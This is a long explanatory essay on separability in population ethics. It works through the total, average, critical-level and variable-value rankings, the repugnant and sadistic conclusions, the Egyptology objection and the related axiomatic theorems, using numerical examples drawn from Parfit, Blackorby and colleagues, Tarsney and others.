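# Separability in population ethics: is it good to add people who are worse off than those who already exist?

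## The populations being compared and what separability says

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. Examples include a couple deciding whether to have another child, a government funding contraception, and a government deciding how hard to fight climate change, which may reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Most ethical thinking compares outcomes that contain the same people, so we can ask who would gain and who would lose. That question is much harder to ask when someone exists in only one of the outcomes.

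Suppose someone could create extra people whose lives would be worth living, though worse than the lives of the people who exist anyway, without making anyone else better or worse off. Much of the dispute about whether this would make the outcome better depends on separability, the principle that a comparison of two outcomes can ignore people whose existence and welfare are the same in both. If separability is true, the newcomers' being worse off than everyone else cannot count against adding them, because the comparison can ignore everyone else.

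A related question is whether it would be worth making existing people worse off in order to have more people. Norihito Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, takes the central problem of population ethics to be how far a society should accept changes in the original population's welfare for the sake of an additional population, and suggests that separability may be the core of the dispute. Separability bears directly on whether it is good to add people when this leaves existing people's welfare unchanged, but settling whether to add people at the expense of existing people's welfare requires other premises.

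### Welfare, and what a ranking is

Welfare is a number for how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it. Zero marks the neutral level, that of a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding for that person. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, count a life as neutral if it is exactly as good for that person as a life with no experiences. They add that other accounts of neutrality exist and that their results do not depend on the choice. Some zero point is still needed because, as Hilary Greaves points out in *Population axiology*, a ranking by total welfare makes sense only relative to one. Using these numbers also requires the large assumption, which Sakamoto makes explicitly, that different people's welfare can be measured on the same scale.

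A population axiology ranks populations, which may differ in size and membership, as better or worse. It is not a theory of what anyone ought to do. Greaves argues that any plausible ethics must include such a ranking, even an ethics that limits how far people must, or may, promote the good. Someone can think that an outcome with an extra happy child is better and still think that nobody has a duty to have that child. On Greaves's account, the ranking implies at most some moral reason to create the child, which other reasons may easily override.

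The ranking is also timeless, in that a population contains everyone who ever lives in some possible history of the world. "Existing people" therefore means the people who exist in both outcomes being compared, whenever they live.

### Four populations and three ways to rank them

Four small populations will do for most purposes:

- A: 100 people at welfare 80.
- A+: the same 100 people at 80, plus 100 others at 40.
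- B: 200 people at 65.
- Z: 20,000 people at 1.

In these illustrations, 80 represents an excellent life, 40 a life clearly worth living but far less good, and 1 a life barely worth living. The letters follow those used by Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who shaped modern population ethics.

A+ comes from A by mere addition, Parfit's term for adding people whose lives are worth living while everyone else's welfare stays the same. In *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, Matthew Rendall illustrates this with a first group living on one continent and a second continent, unknown to them, that someone may populate. B has the same number of people as A+, all equally well off. If they are the same people, going from A+ to B means the better-off hundred lose 15 each and the worse-off hundred gain 25 each.

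Now for the rankings. Write w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the welfare of the n people in a population X.

- Total view: V(X) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- Average view: V(X) = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n
- Critical-level view: V(X) = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

On each view, one population is better than another if its V is higher. The constant c is the critical level, the welfare at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. If c = 0, the critical-level view is the same as the total view. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed the general version in 1984, and its defenders set c above zero. They therefore accept that adding a person whose life is worth living can make the outcome worse.

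That last point depends on distinguishing the critical level from the neutral level. The neutral level concerns what a life is worth to the person living it, while the critical level concerns how adding that life affects the ranking. The terms are easy to confuse because, as Bossert and colleagues observe, when the philosopher John Broome writes of additions that are "ethically neutral", he is talking about critical levels.

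Here are the scores, with two choices of critical level.

| View | A | A+ | B | Z | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,000 | 12,000 | 13,000 | 20,000 | Z, B, A+, A |
| Average | 80 | 60 | 65 | 1 | A, B, A+, Z |
| Critical level 30 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | −580,000 | B, A+, A, Z |
| Critical level 60 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 | −1,180,000 | A, B, A+, Z |

In the critical-level rows with c = 30, each of the original hundred contributes 50 and each newcomer in A+ contributes 10. With c = 60, each of the original hundred contributes 20 and each newcomer contributes −20, so A+ scores 0. The scores only order populations, so a score of 0 does not mean that A+ is worthless or that its people might as well not have lived.

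B ranks above A+ in every row. The two populations are the same size, so a critical level subtracts the same amount from both, and B's higher total also gives it the higher average. These views disagree only when the populations differ in size.

The average view and the critical-level view with c = 60 also rank all four populations in the same order, so a person's ranking of them doesn't show which view that person holds. The two views can rank the populations differently once each also includes people whom the choice does not affect.

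### Sidgwick, Parfit and the repugnant conclusion

The debate over total and average happiness predates Parfit. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked what utilitarians, who hold that right conduct is whatever produces the most happiness, should want if a larger population would be less happy on average. He thought many of them had overlooked the question. He answered that if the goal is happiness on the whole, the happiness of the extra people has to be weighed against what the rest lose. Population should then grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. He rejected the goal of the highest average happiness, which he thought the political economists of Malthus's school were assuming.

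John Q (2026), in the blog essay *Utilitarianism*, regards this as the point where the tradition went wrong. He argues that the early utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to John Stuart Mill, all supported limiting population, and that they cared about present people and the children who would actually be born, not hypothetical extra people who might raise total wellbeing. The evidence for that reading is weaker than it looks, because the same utilitarians accepted Malthus's claim that unchecked population growth pushes most people down to subsistence, and anyone who believes that can also favour small families on the total view. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, list Bentham and Mill among those who arguably endorsed the total view, with varying degrees of clarity.

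Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* made the question famous. His essay *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* sets out the disagreement over a larger population in which everyone is worse off. All sides agree that the larger population is worse in one way. On the average principle, nothing else matters. On the other main view, any extra life worth living is good, so the larger population might be better overall.

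The idea that extra lives can make up for lower welfare, taken far enough, leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people, all with excellent lives, some far larger possible population would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit found this unacceptable. *The Repugnant Conclusion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that he also concluded he had not found a theory that avoids it without running into other trouble. The entry adds that the problem arises for any moral theory on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal, not just for utilitarianism.

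On the total view Z is better than A, which is one instance of the repugnant conclusion. Z is far larger than it needs to be, since 8,001 people at welfare 1 would already beat A. Sakamoto's example is smaller still, with 101 people at 1 beating 10 people at 10. The repugnant conclusion is a claim about every population, however large and well off, so a theory avoids it if there is even one excellent population that no number of barely worthwhile lives could beat. The average view avoids it because adding more people at 1 leaves the average at 1. A critical-level view with c = 30 avoids it because each extra person at 1 lowers the score by 29.

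The repugnant conclusion compares two populations that may have no members in common. It does not describe anyone's welfare falling from 80 to 1.

### Separability

Write X + U for the population made up of everyone in X together with everyone in U. Following Tarsney and Thomas, an axiology is separable if, for any populations X, Y and U:

X + U is better than Y + U exactly when X is better than Y.

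U stands for the unaffected people, or background population. Tarsney and Thomas's suggested examples include past humans and animals, faraway aliens, and anyone now or in the future whom the choice does not affect. Because "exactly when" works in both directions, removing the unaffected people from two outcomes, or adding the same unaffected people to both, does not change their ranking. Economists call this condition utility independence.

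The total view and any critical-level view are separable, because U adds the same sum to both sides, but the average view is not. If 800 people at welfare 20 exist alongside A, there are 900 people with 24,000 units of welfare, an average of about 26.7. If the same 800 exist alongside A+, there are 1,000 people with 28,000 units, an average of 28. So on the average view, A alone is better than A+ alone, but A+ with the 800 is better than A with the 800, even though the 800 are equally well off in both outcomes. The order flips because a newcomer raises the average only if their welfare is above the average of everyone else. The hundred newcomers at 40 lower the average when the others average 80 and raise it when the others average 26.7.

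On the critical-level view with c = 60, the 800 contribute −32,000 to each side, so A stays ahead of A+ by 2,000, as before. The critical-level view differs from the average view in this respect.

An axiology can be separable without adding up raw welfare. Prioritarians, who think that a given gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off, can add up f(w) instead, where w is a person's welfare and f is a function that rises more slowly at higher levels of welfare. Their view is also separable. Tarsney and Thomas call an axiology "additive" if it works by summing some such function over people. Every additive axiology is separable, but a separable axiology might fail to be additive, for example because it leaves some pairs of populations unranked.

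Separability rules out giving weight to how a person fares relative to others. Suppose A+ is worse than A, so adding the hundred people at 40 is bad. If we add a group C of 100 people at welfare 20 to both outcomes, separability implies that A+ with C is worse than A with C. The hundred people at 80 are also in both outcomes, so we can remove them, and it follows that C with the newcomers is worse than C alone. The newcomers are therefore a bad addition next to people at 20 as well, even though they would be better off than those people. An egalitarian who objects to A+ because of the gap between 80 and 40, but would welcome the same newcomers in a poorer world, has to reject separability.

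Separability does not guarantee that newcomers leave other people's welfare unchanged. The original hundred are still at 80 in A+ by stipulation. Real newcomers use land and water, and they also pay taxes and invent things. Sidgwick was not discussing mere addition, since he supposed that the extra people would make the rest somewhat less happy. Separability may not help in such a case, because it lets us ignore only people whose welfare is the same in both populations. Nobody has the same welfare in A and B, so that comparison has to rest on something else.

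Separability also doesn't settle whether an addition is good. On the total view, A+ is better than A by 4,000. With a critical level of 30 it is better by 1,000, with a critical level of 40 the two are equally good, and with a critical level of 60 A+ is worse by 2,000. All of these views are separable. Sakamoto constructs a separable ranking on which the smaller of two populations is always better, whatever anyone's welfare, and rejects it as absolutely unacceptable. The Mere Addition Principle, as Greaves labels it, is the separate claim that a mere addition never makes an outcome worse. Every critical-level view with c above zero violates it.

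Separability and some further conditions together leave only views close to the critical-level family, but they don't settle what the critical level is. Someone who accepts separability can still think A+ is worse than A. They would have to hold that adding those hundred people at 40 makes things worse whoever else exists, and defend this even though people would be glad to live at 40.

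## Thought experiments about people whom no choice affects

The average view can reverse its ranking of two outcomes when the same unaffected people are added to both. This is odd even when those people are 800 anonymous strangers, and many philosophers find it much harder to accept when they are ancient Egyptians.

### The Egyptology objection

Average utilitarianism implies that adding a person is good only if their life is better than the average of everyone else who ever lives. On this view, whether it would be good for a couple to have a child this year depends partly on how well people lived under the pharaohs. Jeff McMahan raised this difficulty in 1981 in *Problems of Population Theory*, and Parfit used the example of ancient Egypt three years later. *The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) quotes Parfit's conclusion that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether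 to have children".

Suppose 100 people live today, all at welfare 60, and a couple could have a child who would have welfare 50, with no effect on anyone else. Suppose also that the only other people who ever live are 100 ancient Egyptians.

| Egyptians' welfare | Average without the child | Average with the child | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40.05 | having the child is better |
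| 70 | 65 | 64.93 | having the child is worse |

The verdict flips when the Egyptians' welfare passes 40, because at 40 the average without the child is exactly 50. The number of Egyptians matters too. If 33 of them lived at 20, the average without the child would be just above 50, and the child would lower it. If there were 34, the average would be just below 50, and the child would raise it.

In every one of these cases, the child adds 50 on the total view and subtracts 10 on a critical-level view with c = 60. You may think the second verdict is wrong, but it doesn't depend on what archaeologists find.

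The complaint is about what the child's value depends on, whether or not anyone can find it out, so it is not answered by saying that we know little about the Egyptians and can leave them out in practice. Grill therefore restates Parfit's point about decisions as a point about the ranking. In Grill's version, a discovery in Egyptology could reveal that a life we thought was making things better is making them worse.

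This dependence also does not fade as the number of strangers grows. The child's effect on the average shrinks, but the ranking depends only on whether the child raises or lowers the average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as unaffected people become more numerous, the average view comes to rank outcomes as a critical-level view would, with the critical level at those people's average welfare. They mean this as a result about large worlds in general, but applied to the couple it implies that, if enough people lived before them, the average view favours having the child only if the child would be better off than the dead were on average.

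### Averaging within generations

Grill wants to keep averages and be rid of the Egyptians. The appeal of an average, on Grill's account, is that a high one tells us that a population is flourishing, whereas a huge total may come from a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. Grill therefore divides time into periods, such as years, takes the average lifetime welfare of the people whose lives begin in each period, and adds up the averages:

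V(X) = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₜ

Here a₁ is the average for the first birth cohort, a₂ the average for the next, and so on to the last.

The reason to count a life only in the year it begins is that the alternatives reward early death. Suppose each life counted in every year it lasted, and take two people, one of whom lives to 80 with welfare 90. If the other also lives to 80, with welfare 50, the yearly averages sum to 5,600. If the other dies at 70 and so has welfare 48, the sum rises by 130 to 5,730, even though that person is two units worse off.

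If the 100 moderns are instead one cohort and the Egyptians another, the score with the Egyptians at 20 is 80 without the child and 79.90 with it. With the Egyptians at 70, the scores are 130 and 129.90. The child lowers the score by a tenth of a unit either way, so the Egyptians' welfare no longer affects the verdict. The welfare of the child's contemporaries still does, and it is now the only reason for the verdict against having the child.

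Grill acknowledges that a more general worry remains. Having a happier brother, or a larger number of happy brothers, doesn't seem to make anyone's own life less valuable. Grill agrees with this about people who already exist but doubts that it is true of future people. Suppose a trust fund will benefit someone born in 2207, and we then learn that twice as many people as expected will be born that year. Grill is willing to say that the benefit is worth half what we thought. The resulting proposal is to average only over future lives that are worth living and to value all other lives in some other way, which Grill leaves to be worked out.

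In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) reply that a shared birth date is no better a reason than a shared planet for one life to affect the value of another. They imagine an ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child whose life would be worth living. The Egyptians are now her contemporaries, living across an ocean that nobody she knows could cross. If they are prosperous enough, her child will fall below the average for its cohort, and on Grill's view it would be bad to have it. Beings in a galaxy too distant to exchange a message with in a human lifetime would matter in the same way. If the average includes other species, so would fish, and it might even be wise to delay conceiving a happy child if periodical cicadas are hatching that year, because the child would raise the average of a smaller cohort by more.

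Averaging over humans only would deal with the fish and the cicadas but not the Mesoamerican. Grill's restriction to future lives worth living doesn't help either, since the child and its whole cohort may be such lives from the Mesoamerican's point of view.

Special relativity raises a further difficulty about the aliens. When two events are so far apart that no light signal could pass between them, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which happened first without any of them being mistaken. A distant alien's birth cohort, and therefore which outcome is better, would depend on how fast the person comparing the outcomes is moving.

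Tarsney and colleagues regard their last objection as decisive. It compares two outcomes for three people, i, j and k. In the second outcome, j is born one period later and all three are one unit worse off.

| | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Person i | 11, born in period 2 | 10, born in period 2 |
| Person j | 21, born in period 1 | 20, born in period 2 |
| Person k | 31, born in period 1 | 30, born in period 1 |
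| Average, period 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average, period 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

Moving j removes a below-average member from the first cohort and adds an above-average one to the second, so both averages rise even though everybody is worse off. Statisticians call this the Okie paradox, after Will Rogers's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. The total falls from 63 to 60 and the plain average from 21 to 20, so the total and average views, which Grill hoped to improve on, correctly rank the change as worse.

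The example assumes, as Grill does, that the same person could have been born in a different period, for instance from a frozen embryo. Someone who denies this must treat j as two different possible people. That hardly helps the view, because i and k still lose and the child who is born is still the worse off of the two possible children.

Averaging within groups also runs into trouble when the groups are based not on birth cohorts but on relationships that do seem to matter morally, such as kinship or citizenship. These relationships do not sort people into separate groups. I have one with my grandmother, she had one with hers, and a long enough chain of grandmothers leads back to ancient Egypt. Following the whole chain puts the Egyptians in my group, while cutting it anywhere separates two people who did matter to one another. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that there is no viable option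 between putting everyone in a single group, which gives the average view, and putting each person in a group alone, which gives the total view.

That conclusion about adding up averages does not by itself imply that the ranking must ignore unaffected people altogether, and in some cases ignoring them seems wrong.

### Cases against full separability

Tarsney and colleagues give the example of inequality within a community. An egalitarian might care about gaps in welfare only between people who stand in certain relationships, such as trading with one another or belonging to the same political community. One simple version of this view takes total welfare and subtracts some amount k for each unit of difference in welfare between each pair of people who share a community.

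Suppose the child at 50 joins a community of 100 people at 60. This creates 100 new pairs, each with a gap of 10. If k = 0.01, the penalty is 10 and the child's contribution is 40. If k = 0.06, the penalty is 60 and the contribution is −10, so it would be better not to have the child. If the neighbours were also at 50, there would be no penalty and the child would contribute 50. The choice doesn't affect the neighbours, but the verdict depends on how well off they are, so this view is not separable. The Egyptians make no difference to the verdict because they share no community with the child.

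Tarsney and colleagues do not endorse such a view. They say only that it is not implausible in the way that consulting Egyptologists is.

The case is easy to overrate, though. Growing up much poorer or sicker than everyone around you tends to make your life go worse, but the figure of 50 already includes any such harm to the child, so a reader who still feels sorry for the child may be counting the harm twice. Each new person also brings new gaps and new grounds for complaint, so in terms of equality alone it would be better to create nobody. *The future of equality* calls this the Anti-Natalist objection to egalitarianism. An egalitarian can answer that equality is only one consideration among several, as the contribution of 40 above illustrates, but the thought experiment doesn't show how large k should be.

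Greaves observes that adding another person at some good level of welfare perhaps seems more worthwhile if only ten people would otherwise ever live than if there were already 100 billion. Some philosophers have developed this thought into variable-value views, on which an extra person counts for less as the population grows.

Part of the attraction comes from an extra person's effects on other people's welfare, which separability allows us to count. When few people are left, one more may determine whether there are any descendants, and a larger group can sustain medicine, music and much else that a group of ten can't. Greaves's wording excludes descendants by fixing the number of people who will ever live. To exclude the other effects, we could imagine, as Grill does for a related purpose, that the extra people are exact copies of existing ones, who bring their own welfare but nothing new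 to the culture. I suspect that many readers will then find adding the eleventh person less urgent.

The case is also less like real extinction than it looks, because something like a hundred billion humans have already lived, and they count too. If extra people count for less as the number who have ever lived grows, then the next child born to ten survivors of a catastrophe would count for about as little as a child born today. A theory could avoid this by counting only the people alive at the time, but its defenders would then have to explain why the Mesoamerican's decision should depend on how many Egyptians are alive. John Broome, whom Grill quotes, suggests instead that if humanity has a value of its own, "the first few people will be especially valuable". The first few people lived long ago, so this suggestion doesn't affect any choice we face.

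The remaining case concerns what lives are like rather than how many there are. In *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill describes two worlds with the same vast population. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and no two lives are much alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill judges Variety better, and most readers will probably find that judgement appealing.

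Most theories of population ethics imply the opposite, by the following argument. If everyone in Variety were raised to the level of its best-off member, the result would be better than Variety, since nobody would lose and almost everyone would gain. The result would also have the same number of people at each level of welfare as Homogeneity. If only those numbers matter, the two are equally good, so Homogeneity is better than Variety.

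To avoid this, MacAskill lets the value of an additional life or experience depend on how many similar ones already exist. In a simplified version that ignores overlap between similar kinds, a total of x units of positive welfare of one kind contributes x / (x + 1) to the value of the world. Suppose we can add either a life of a common kind at welfare 2 or a life of a rare kind at welfare 1. If nobody else exists, the common life contributes 0.67 and the rare one 0.5, so the common life is better. If unaffected people already supply 3 units of the common kind, the common life adds only 0.08 (from 0.75 to 0.83) while the rare one still adds 0.5, so the rare life is better. The unaffected people matter, however remote they are, because their lives resemble the common one.

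On MacAskill's proposal, the Egyptians do not affect the value of adding people now if their lives were unlike any that we might create. If the lives are alike, the Egyptians hardly matter until the number of near-copies becomes enormous. MacAskill adds that if perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to take this into account before making another. That is a fair reply to the objection as Parfit put it, but it is less reassuring about aliens. If enough beings very much like us existed somewhere we can never observe, they would greatly reduce the value of new people here, and we have no way to find out whether they exist.

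According to *The reified referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a deeper objection, that the variety benefits no one. MacAskill answered that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about any individual's experience. This answer is consistent, but then the case will persuade only people who think an outcome can be better without being better for anyone in it. The case also relies on exact copies, and no human society has yet had to choose between copies and distinct people.

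### From remote strangers to everyone

The cases of the Egyptians, the Mesoamerican and the aliens directly support only a restricted principle, that a comparison can ignore unaffected people who have no morally significant relationship with anyone else in the outcomes. Full separability lets us ignore all unaffected people, including neighbours and siblings. Tarsney and colleagues say explicitly that accepting the Egyptology objection does not commit anyone to the stronger principle. On how far the objection does support that principle, they cite Teruji Thomas's 2022 handbook chapter, *Separability in Population Ethics*.

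Whether the restricted principle implies full separability depends on whether anything besides welfare counts. Suppose that two populations are equally good whenever they have the same number of people at each welfare level, a condition known as anonymity. In any comparison that includes unaffected neighbours, we can then replace the neighbours in both outcomes with remote strangers at the same welfare levels without changing how good either outcome is. The restricted principle lets us ignore the strangers, so we can ignore the neighbours too, as full separability requires.

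An opponent of full separability who agrees that the ancient Egyptians are irrelevant to whether we should add people therefore has to give up anonymity. Egalitarians who care about communities can easily do so, since they already think it matters who is related to whom as well as how well off people are. Variable-value views usually keep anonymity, and those that do face the full Egyptology objection, because they count remote strangers among the many people whose existence makes extra people count for less. MacAskill gives up anonymity but still cannot accept the restricted principle as it stands, because on the variety view sufficiently similar strangers matter at any distance.

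The restricted principle is sometimes enough to judge whether it is good to add people who are worse off than those who already exist. If the people on Rendall's two continents have no morally significant relationship with each other, then adding people at welfare level 40 alongside people at 80 is good exactly when it would be good alongside equally remote people at 20. Once the two groups trade with each other or share a government, the example of the Egyptians no longer supports ignoring the better-off group, and a different argument is needed.

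## Theorems: what separability commits a theory to

Economists have proved that full separability, together with a few conditions that most of them find uncontroversial, allows only one family of rankings of populations. Each ranking assigns a number to every life and adds the numbers up. The rankings differ only in how much priority they give to badly off people and where they set the critical level. The critical level alone determines whether it is good to add people at 40 to a world where everyone else is at 80.

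### Unaffected people's welfare and their existence

*The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) starts from a dilemma that Parfit discussed in the 1970s. A single parent has a disabled child whose life will be exactly neutral without extra help. The parent can spend the family's spare resources on this child, or have a second child and spend them on that one. The paper adds one other person to the example, Euclid, who is long dead and whose welfare is e.

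| | Parent | First child | Second child | Euclid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the first child | 6 | 5 | never exists | e |
| Have a second child | 6 | 0 | 6 | e |

As with the Egyptians, which choice is better on the average view depends on the life of someone long dead. Helping the first child is better if e = 4, and having the second is better if e = −10. On the total view, having the second child is better by 1 whatever Euclid's life was like. On a critical-level view, helping the first child is better if c is above 1.

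Blackorby and colleagues distinguish two conditions that would stop facts about Euclid from affecting the ranking. *Utility independence* requires that the ranking not depend on how well off the unaffected people are. *Existence independence*, which we have been calling separability, also requires that it not depend on whether they exist at all. Sakamoto, however, uses "utility independence" for the stronger condition.

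A ranking can satisfy the weaker condition and violate the stronger one if its critical level depends on the number of people. Suppose the critical level is 0 for populations of up to three people and 9 for larger ones. The first four people then count for their full welfare, and everyone after them counts for their welfare minus 9. Helping the first child scores 11 + e and having the second scores 12 + e, so having the second child is better for every value of e. Now suppose that Euclid had a twin brother who was equally well off. The scores become 11 + 2e and 3 + 2e, so helping the first child is better. The choice therefore depends on whether Euclid had a brother, but not on how well off Euclid was.

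Blackorby and colleagues grant that someone could defend this by appealing to the total number of people who ever live, but they prefer existence independence because of cases like the following. Suppose a group of humans founds a colony near a distant star and permanently loses contact with Earth. It seems that the colonists should be able to make an important decision without knowing how many people are living on Earth. Similarly, anyone who thinks our decisions shouldn't depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were will probably think they shouldn't depend on how many Egyptians there were either.

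### The theorem

Besides existence independence, the theorem uses five conditions:

- **Completeness and transitivity.** For any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good, and the ranking contains no cycles.
- **Anonymity.** As before, only the number of people at each welfare level matters.
- **Strong Pareto.** If the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better.
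- **Continuity.** For a fixed population, a tiny change in welfare never makes the ranking jump. This excludes views on which the smallest gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to others.
- **Existence of critical levels.** For every population there is some welfare level at which adding one more person would make things neither better nor worse.

The only rankings that satisfy all of these are those that score a population by

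V(X) = [g(w₁) − g(c)] + [g(w₂) − g(c)] + … + [g(wₙ) − g(c)]

where c is a fixed critical level and g is some continuous function that rises with welfare. If g(w) = w, this is the critical-level view, and if c = 0 as well, it is the total view. If g rises more slowly at higher levels, the ranking is prioritarian.

Since g always rises, g(w) − g(c) is positive exactly when w is greater than c. A prioritarian and a utilitarian who agree about c therefore agree about every mere addition, however much priority the prioritarian gives to the badly off. g matters only when some people's gains have to be weighed against others' losses, as in the move from A+ to B.

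### One critical level for every population

For the proof, suppose that adding one person at level c to some population X is neutral, and let Y be any other population.

1. X and X with the extra person are equally good.
2. By separability, they remain equally good if we add Y to both. So X + Y is exactly as good as X + Y with the extra person.
3. The members of X are now unaffected people in this comparison, so separability lets us remove them. Y is therefore exactly as good as Y with the extra person.

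So c is also the critical level for Y, which could be any population. Sakamoto's version of this argument needs only one population with one critical level. Someone who accepts separability and judges that adding one person at 30 to A would be neutral must also accept that adding a person at 30 is neutral in a paradise, in a famine and in a world of ten people. The argument fails at step 2 on the average view, because adding someone at 80 is neutral when only the hundred people in A exist but an improvement when there are also a hundred people at 20.

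Once c is fixed, we can compare populations of different sizes by adding people at c to the smaller one until the sizes match, since this makes it neither better nor worse. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, point out that the critical levels and the rankings of equal-sized populations together determine the whole ranking. To compare A with A+, we add 100 people at c to A, so that both have 200 people. If g(w) = w and c = 30, the enlarged A has a total of 11,000 and A+ has 12,000, so A+ is better by 1,000. If c = 60, the enlarged A has 14,000 and is better by 2,000. The critical-level scores gave the same differences.

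The remaining step is to rank populations of the same size. Separability implies that the trade-off between any two people's welfare does not depend on how anyone else fares. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, given continuity and at least three people, any ranking with this property orders populations by the sum of some function of each person's welfare. Anonymity makes this function, g, the same for everyone. Subtracting g(c) for each person, including those added as padding, cancels the padding and leaves the formula above.

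Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, reach an additive formula with even fewer assumptions. Instead of starting from welfare numbers, they describe a population by how many people occupy each possible "position", such as an income, a state of health or a whole course of life. They assume that the ranking of populations is complete and transitive, and add two more conditions. *Union*, which is separability for positions, requires that one population is at least as good as another if and only if this remains true when the same third population joins both. Under the *Archimedean* condition, no difference is infinitely weightier than another, so enough copies of any improvement can outweigh any loss. It follows that we can assign each position a number such that populations rank by the sum of their members' numbers. The ranking also fixes the zero point, because adding a person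 in some position is good if its number is positive and bad if its number is negative.

Rusonik and Gilboa interpret the zero as the point at which the planner thinks a person would be indifferent between existing and not existing, but the theorem does not require this. A planner could give a negative number to a position that its occupant would be glad to have, as a critical-level view with c = 60 does to a life at 40. So the derived zero is a critical level. Calling it the neutral level assumes that the two levels are equal, which defenders of positive critical levels deny.

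They also say that they do not necessarily regard their theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, and they raise doubts about each condition. Under the Archimedean condition, they point out, one person's death would be outweighed if enough people earned $1,100 a month rather than $1,000. Someone who cares about envy or empathy may reject Union, though they note that such a critic could instead build comparisons into the positions, so that having an income of x while others have 2x is a different position from having x while everyone has x. This preserves Union, but Union then no longer implies anything about whether to ignore the better-off group. If the newcomers in A+ occupy the position "40 next to people at 80", taking away the people at 80 changes the newcomers' position.

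### Where to set the critical level

If separability holds, then, the dispute about adding worse-off people is a dispute about one number, and every value of it has a cost.

If c = 0, the repugnant conclusion follows for the prioritarian versions as well as the total view. Since g(1) − g(0) is positive, enough lives at level 1 will have a higher total score than any excellent population.

If c is positive, the repugnant conclusion does not follow, but the sadistic conclusion does. Take c = 30 and g(w) = w. Adding one person at −10 lowers the score by 40, and adding two people at 5 lowers it by 50. It is therefore better to add one person whose life is worth avoiding than two people whose lives are worth living. (If c were negative, it would be good to add some people whose lives are not worth living, even with no one else gaining, and Blackorby and colleagues reject such views outright.)

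Blackorby and colleagues accept the sadistic conclusion and give two reasons why it is not as bad as it sounds. The first is that it adds nothing objectionable to what a critical level already implies. Suppose the critical level is 30, so that one person at −10 gives a score of −40. Replacing them with one person at 5 raises the score to −25, which is surely right. Adding a second person at 5 lowers it to −50. Only this last step is disputable, and anyone who accepts a critical level of 30 already agrees that adding a person at 5 makes things worse. This correctly identifies the disputable step, but an opponent can use the same steps to argue that the critical level must be lower. If it is incredible that one life at −10 is better than two at 5, and replacing −10 with 5 is plainly an improvement, then adding the second person at 5 cannot be so bad.

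Their other reason is that the sadistic conclusion need not concern us when average welfare is above c. This depends on their definition, which compares a whole population of bad lives with a whole population of good lives. The good lives can rank lower only if their average is below 30. Sakamoto instead compares additions to an existing population. Adding one person at −10 to A lowers the score from 5,000 to 4,960, while adding two people at 5 lowers it to 4,950. Average welfare stays above 78 in both cases. The comparison can therefore arise in a thriving world, if adding nobody is not an option.

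Raising or lowering a positive critical level eases one problem and worsens another. Sakamoto proves that separability, a single critical level and weak conditions about equality and improvement imply the weak repugnant conclusion, on which any population, however excellent, is worse than some large enough population living just above c. With c = 30, a population of 5,001 people at 31 is better than the hundred people at 80 in A. This seems less troubling the higher c is, since people just above a high critical level have very good lives. But a high critical level has the opposite problem. With c = 60, one person at 60 scores 0 and a billion people at 59 score minus a billion, so a single life at 60 is better than a billion lives that are very nearly as good. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) makes the same objection and adds that a medium level does not help much.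 With c = 30, one person at 31 is better than any number of people at 30.

Weakening separability slightly does not remove the choice either. Blackorby and colleagues prove that no ranking can satisfy their basic conditions and utility independence while avoiding negative critical levels, the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion. To avoid all three, a ranking that meets the basic conditions would have to depend on the welfare of unaffected people, not just their number.

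### Rankings that give up separability

Sakamoto shows that, for complete rankings, separability is equivalent to this requirement: if one group of people is better than another, adding the better group to any population gives a better result than adding the other, and likewise for "at least as good". Anyone who gives up separability must therefore accept that adding the better of two groups sometimes does not give the better result. The theories below differ in when this happens.

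**Variable-value views** multiply average welfare by a function of population size:

V(X) = d(n) × average welfare

The philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng developed views of this kind in the 1980s. The function d rises in proportion to the number of people at first and then levels off, so the view resembles the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate this with d equal to 1, 2, 2.6 and 3 for populations of one, two, three, and four or more. The critical level is then 0 for one person, 0.31 of the existing average for two, 0.47 for three and the whole average from four people onwards. Adding someone worse off than the existing average can therefore be good when the population is small, but is bad when it is large.

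One problem is that the critical level becomes negative when the average is negative. If two people live at 6 and −14, the average view puts the critical level at −4 and counts adding someone at −2 as an improvement. To fix this, Hurka suggested switching to the total view whenever the average is zero or below. A second problem is harder to fix. If the fraction never falls as the population grows, a variable-value view can escape the repugnant conclusion only by approaching the average view for large populations, so it shares that view's problems when there are many people. Its defenders must also say which numbers count as large. Blackorby and colleagues find it hard to imagine doing this without appealing to how many people the solar system or the universe can support, which would confuse what is valuable with what is possible.

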